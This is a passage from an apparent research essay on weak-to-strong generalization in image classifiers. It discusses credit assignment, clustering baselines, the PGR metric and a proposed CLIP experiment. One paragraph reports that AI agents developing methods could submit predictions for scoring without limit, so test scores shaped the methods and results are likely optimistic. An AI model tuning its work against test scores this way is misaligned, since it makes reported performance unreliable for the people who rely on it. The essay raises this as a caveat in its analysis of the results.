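Even with a baseline from the same network, subtraction can't determine how to divide the credit between the baseline and the weak labels. Suppose a CLIP network scores 69% using class names, 64% using weak labels without the names, and 72% using both. If we count the names first, the weak labels add 3 points. If we count the weak labels first, they account for nearly all of the 64 points and the names add 8.

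The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for such cases, averages each source's contribution over the possible orders of adding them. It would assign about 33.5 points to the weak labels and 38.5 to the names. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't show which source the network actually used. Either source alone is enough for most of the gain here, because both depend on the same features.

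Two classifiers with equal accuracy may also be right about different images. If the student and a clustering both score 64%, the images they both classify correctly could make up anywhere from 28% to 64% of the test set. The rescored PGR would be zero throughout this range. At 64%, training on the labels led the student to classify the same images correctly as the clustering. At 28%, the student learned many distinctions that the clustering missed, but failed to learn just as many that the clustering found. Comparing predictions image by image would distinguish these cases, but the published tables give only totals.

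### Cluster names taken from true labels

The clustering floors in the first table are best-match accuracies, which use the true labels to name the clusters. On a strict reading, DINO therefore has no label-free baseline above chance. The floor would then stay at AlexNet's 56.6%, and the ViT-B/8 student's recovered performance would stay at 42%.

That reading is too strict for judging the selection claim, which allows weak labels to supply the cluster names. A better floor for this purpose is the accuracy of clusters named by AlexNet's votes. If wrong names reduced the hypothetical 60% to 58%, the student's score would be 6.2 / 16.9, or 37%. This floor is no longer label-free, so the score now measures only how much the student gained from AlexNet's labels beyond what they provide by naming the clusters.

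### Combining weak labels with a baseline

The rescored PGR treats weak labels and the label-free baseline as alternatives, although a method can use both. Class prototype learning, for example, trains a zero-shot CLIP classifier on weak labels. Its rescored PGR on Clipart depends on the unreported zero-shot accuracy. The score would be about 48% if that accuracy was 72%, but would stay at 84% if it was 60%, because the supervisor's accuracy would then be the floor.

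Wen and colleagues give stronger evidence that combinations can work, from a task where language models judge which of two chat replies people prefer. One method first searches the strong model's internal features, without labels, for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The search can't tell which end means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the weak labels, which amounts to naming two clusters by vote. It then gives more weight to examples on which the direction and the weak labels agree, and rewards the model for keeping its preference when the replies swap places. Its PGR was 0.93. Another method, which reached 0.78, starts from the strong model's own preferences, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong, and corrects those labels. Most of the hand-tuned baselines, which included zero-shot prompting, scored around 0.2.

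These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. AI agents developed the methods and could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so test scores also guided development. One of the two best methods relied heavily on the strong model's zero-shot predictions. Anthropic reports that this method reached a PGR of 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code, where those predictions were much less accurate. One of the leading methods gave an improvement within the noise on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, because the model's own preferences were too weak a signal to correct many labels.

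Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of combination, joining unsupervised methods with training on easy examples. Some combinations outperformed the individual methods, but none was reliable across the three difficulties they studied.

Weak labels may still be useful even when a baseline beats a student trained on them. For example, CLIP leads AlexNet by 12 points, but AlexNet's labels might correct some of CLIP's mistakes.

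### An experiment with one network

Most of these uncertainties come from comparing results across different networks, images and training methods, and a single experiment could remove them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) is a partial model for the design. It compares its label-free method with zero-shot prompting, training on true labels and training on ordinary human labels.

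For images, the best choice of network is CLIP's ViT-B/16, because it is close in size to the original student and has a text encoder. The researchers would keep its image features frozen and use the same 40,000 ImageNet validation images throughout, with the other 10,000 for testing. They would then build five classifiers:

| Classifier | Information about the classes |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on weak labels | 40,000 weak labels |
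| Clusters named by weak labels | 40,000 weak labels, used only as votes |
| Clusters named by a few true labels | 1,000 true labels, one per cluster |
| Zero-shot classifier | 1,000 class names |
| Probe that starts from class names | 1,000 class names and 40,000 weak labels |

A probe trained on the true labels would set the ceiling. The three classifiers that don't use class names should also be run on DINO's ViT-B/8 to connect the results with the original experiment. The clusters named by true labels would need only one label each, for the image nearest the cluster's centre. Comparing their accuracy with that of a probe trained on the same 1,000 labels would show how much of it came from the clustering.

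An ordinary probe's loss is convex, so a probe that starts from class names will, with enough training, make practically the same predictions as one that starts anywhere else. To preserve the influence of the class names, the researchers would have to stop training early or penalize the probe for moving away from them. They should choose the stopping point or penalty by agreement with held-out weak labels, since using true labels would give this classifier an unfair advantage. They should choose every setting of the other weakly supervised classifiers the same way.

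The researchers should vary the supervisor's accuracy, from perhaps 20% to 70%, and the kind of mistakes it makes. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that a pretrained student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's systematic error (bias). The researchers should therefore compare real weak labels with randomly corrupted true labels at each level of accuracy.

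If the probe trained on weak labels scored 64% and the clusters named by the same labels scored 63%, nearly all the labels' value would come from naming the clusters. If the clusters scored 55% instead, the individual labels would also have helped the probe place the boundaries between classes. If the clusters scored higher than the probe, training on individual labels would probably have taught the probe some of the supervisor's mistakes. If clusters named by weak labels scored much lower than clusters named by true labels, that would suggest the weak labels had given some clusters the wrong names.

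On CLIP, the zero-shot classifier would show whether class names are more useful than the supervisor's labels for the same features. The probe that starts from those names would show what the labels add. If it beat both the zero-shot classifier and the ordinary probe, the names and labels would complement each other. If it only matched the zero-shot classifier, the labels would have added nothing measurable, and if it scored lower, they would have hurt performance, as in chess.

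The selection claim also predicts that as the supervisor gets worse, the accuracy of the named clusters will stay nearly flat until the votes assign wrong names. The ordinary probe should follow the same pattern. If the probe's accuracy instead rose steadily with the supervisor's, the labels would be doing more than selecting a distinction. If it rose steadily with real weak labels but stayed flat with randomly corrupted ones, the supervisor's systematic mistakes would be the cause.

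The differences may be small, so the researchers should repeat the experiment over at least five random splits and publish the prediction for every test image. Comparing two classifiers image by image can detect smaller differences than comparing their overall accuracy, as long as the classifiers agree on most images.
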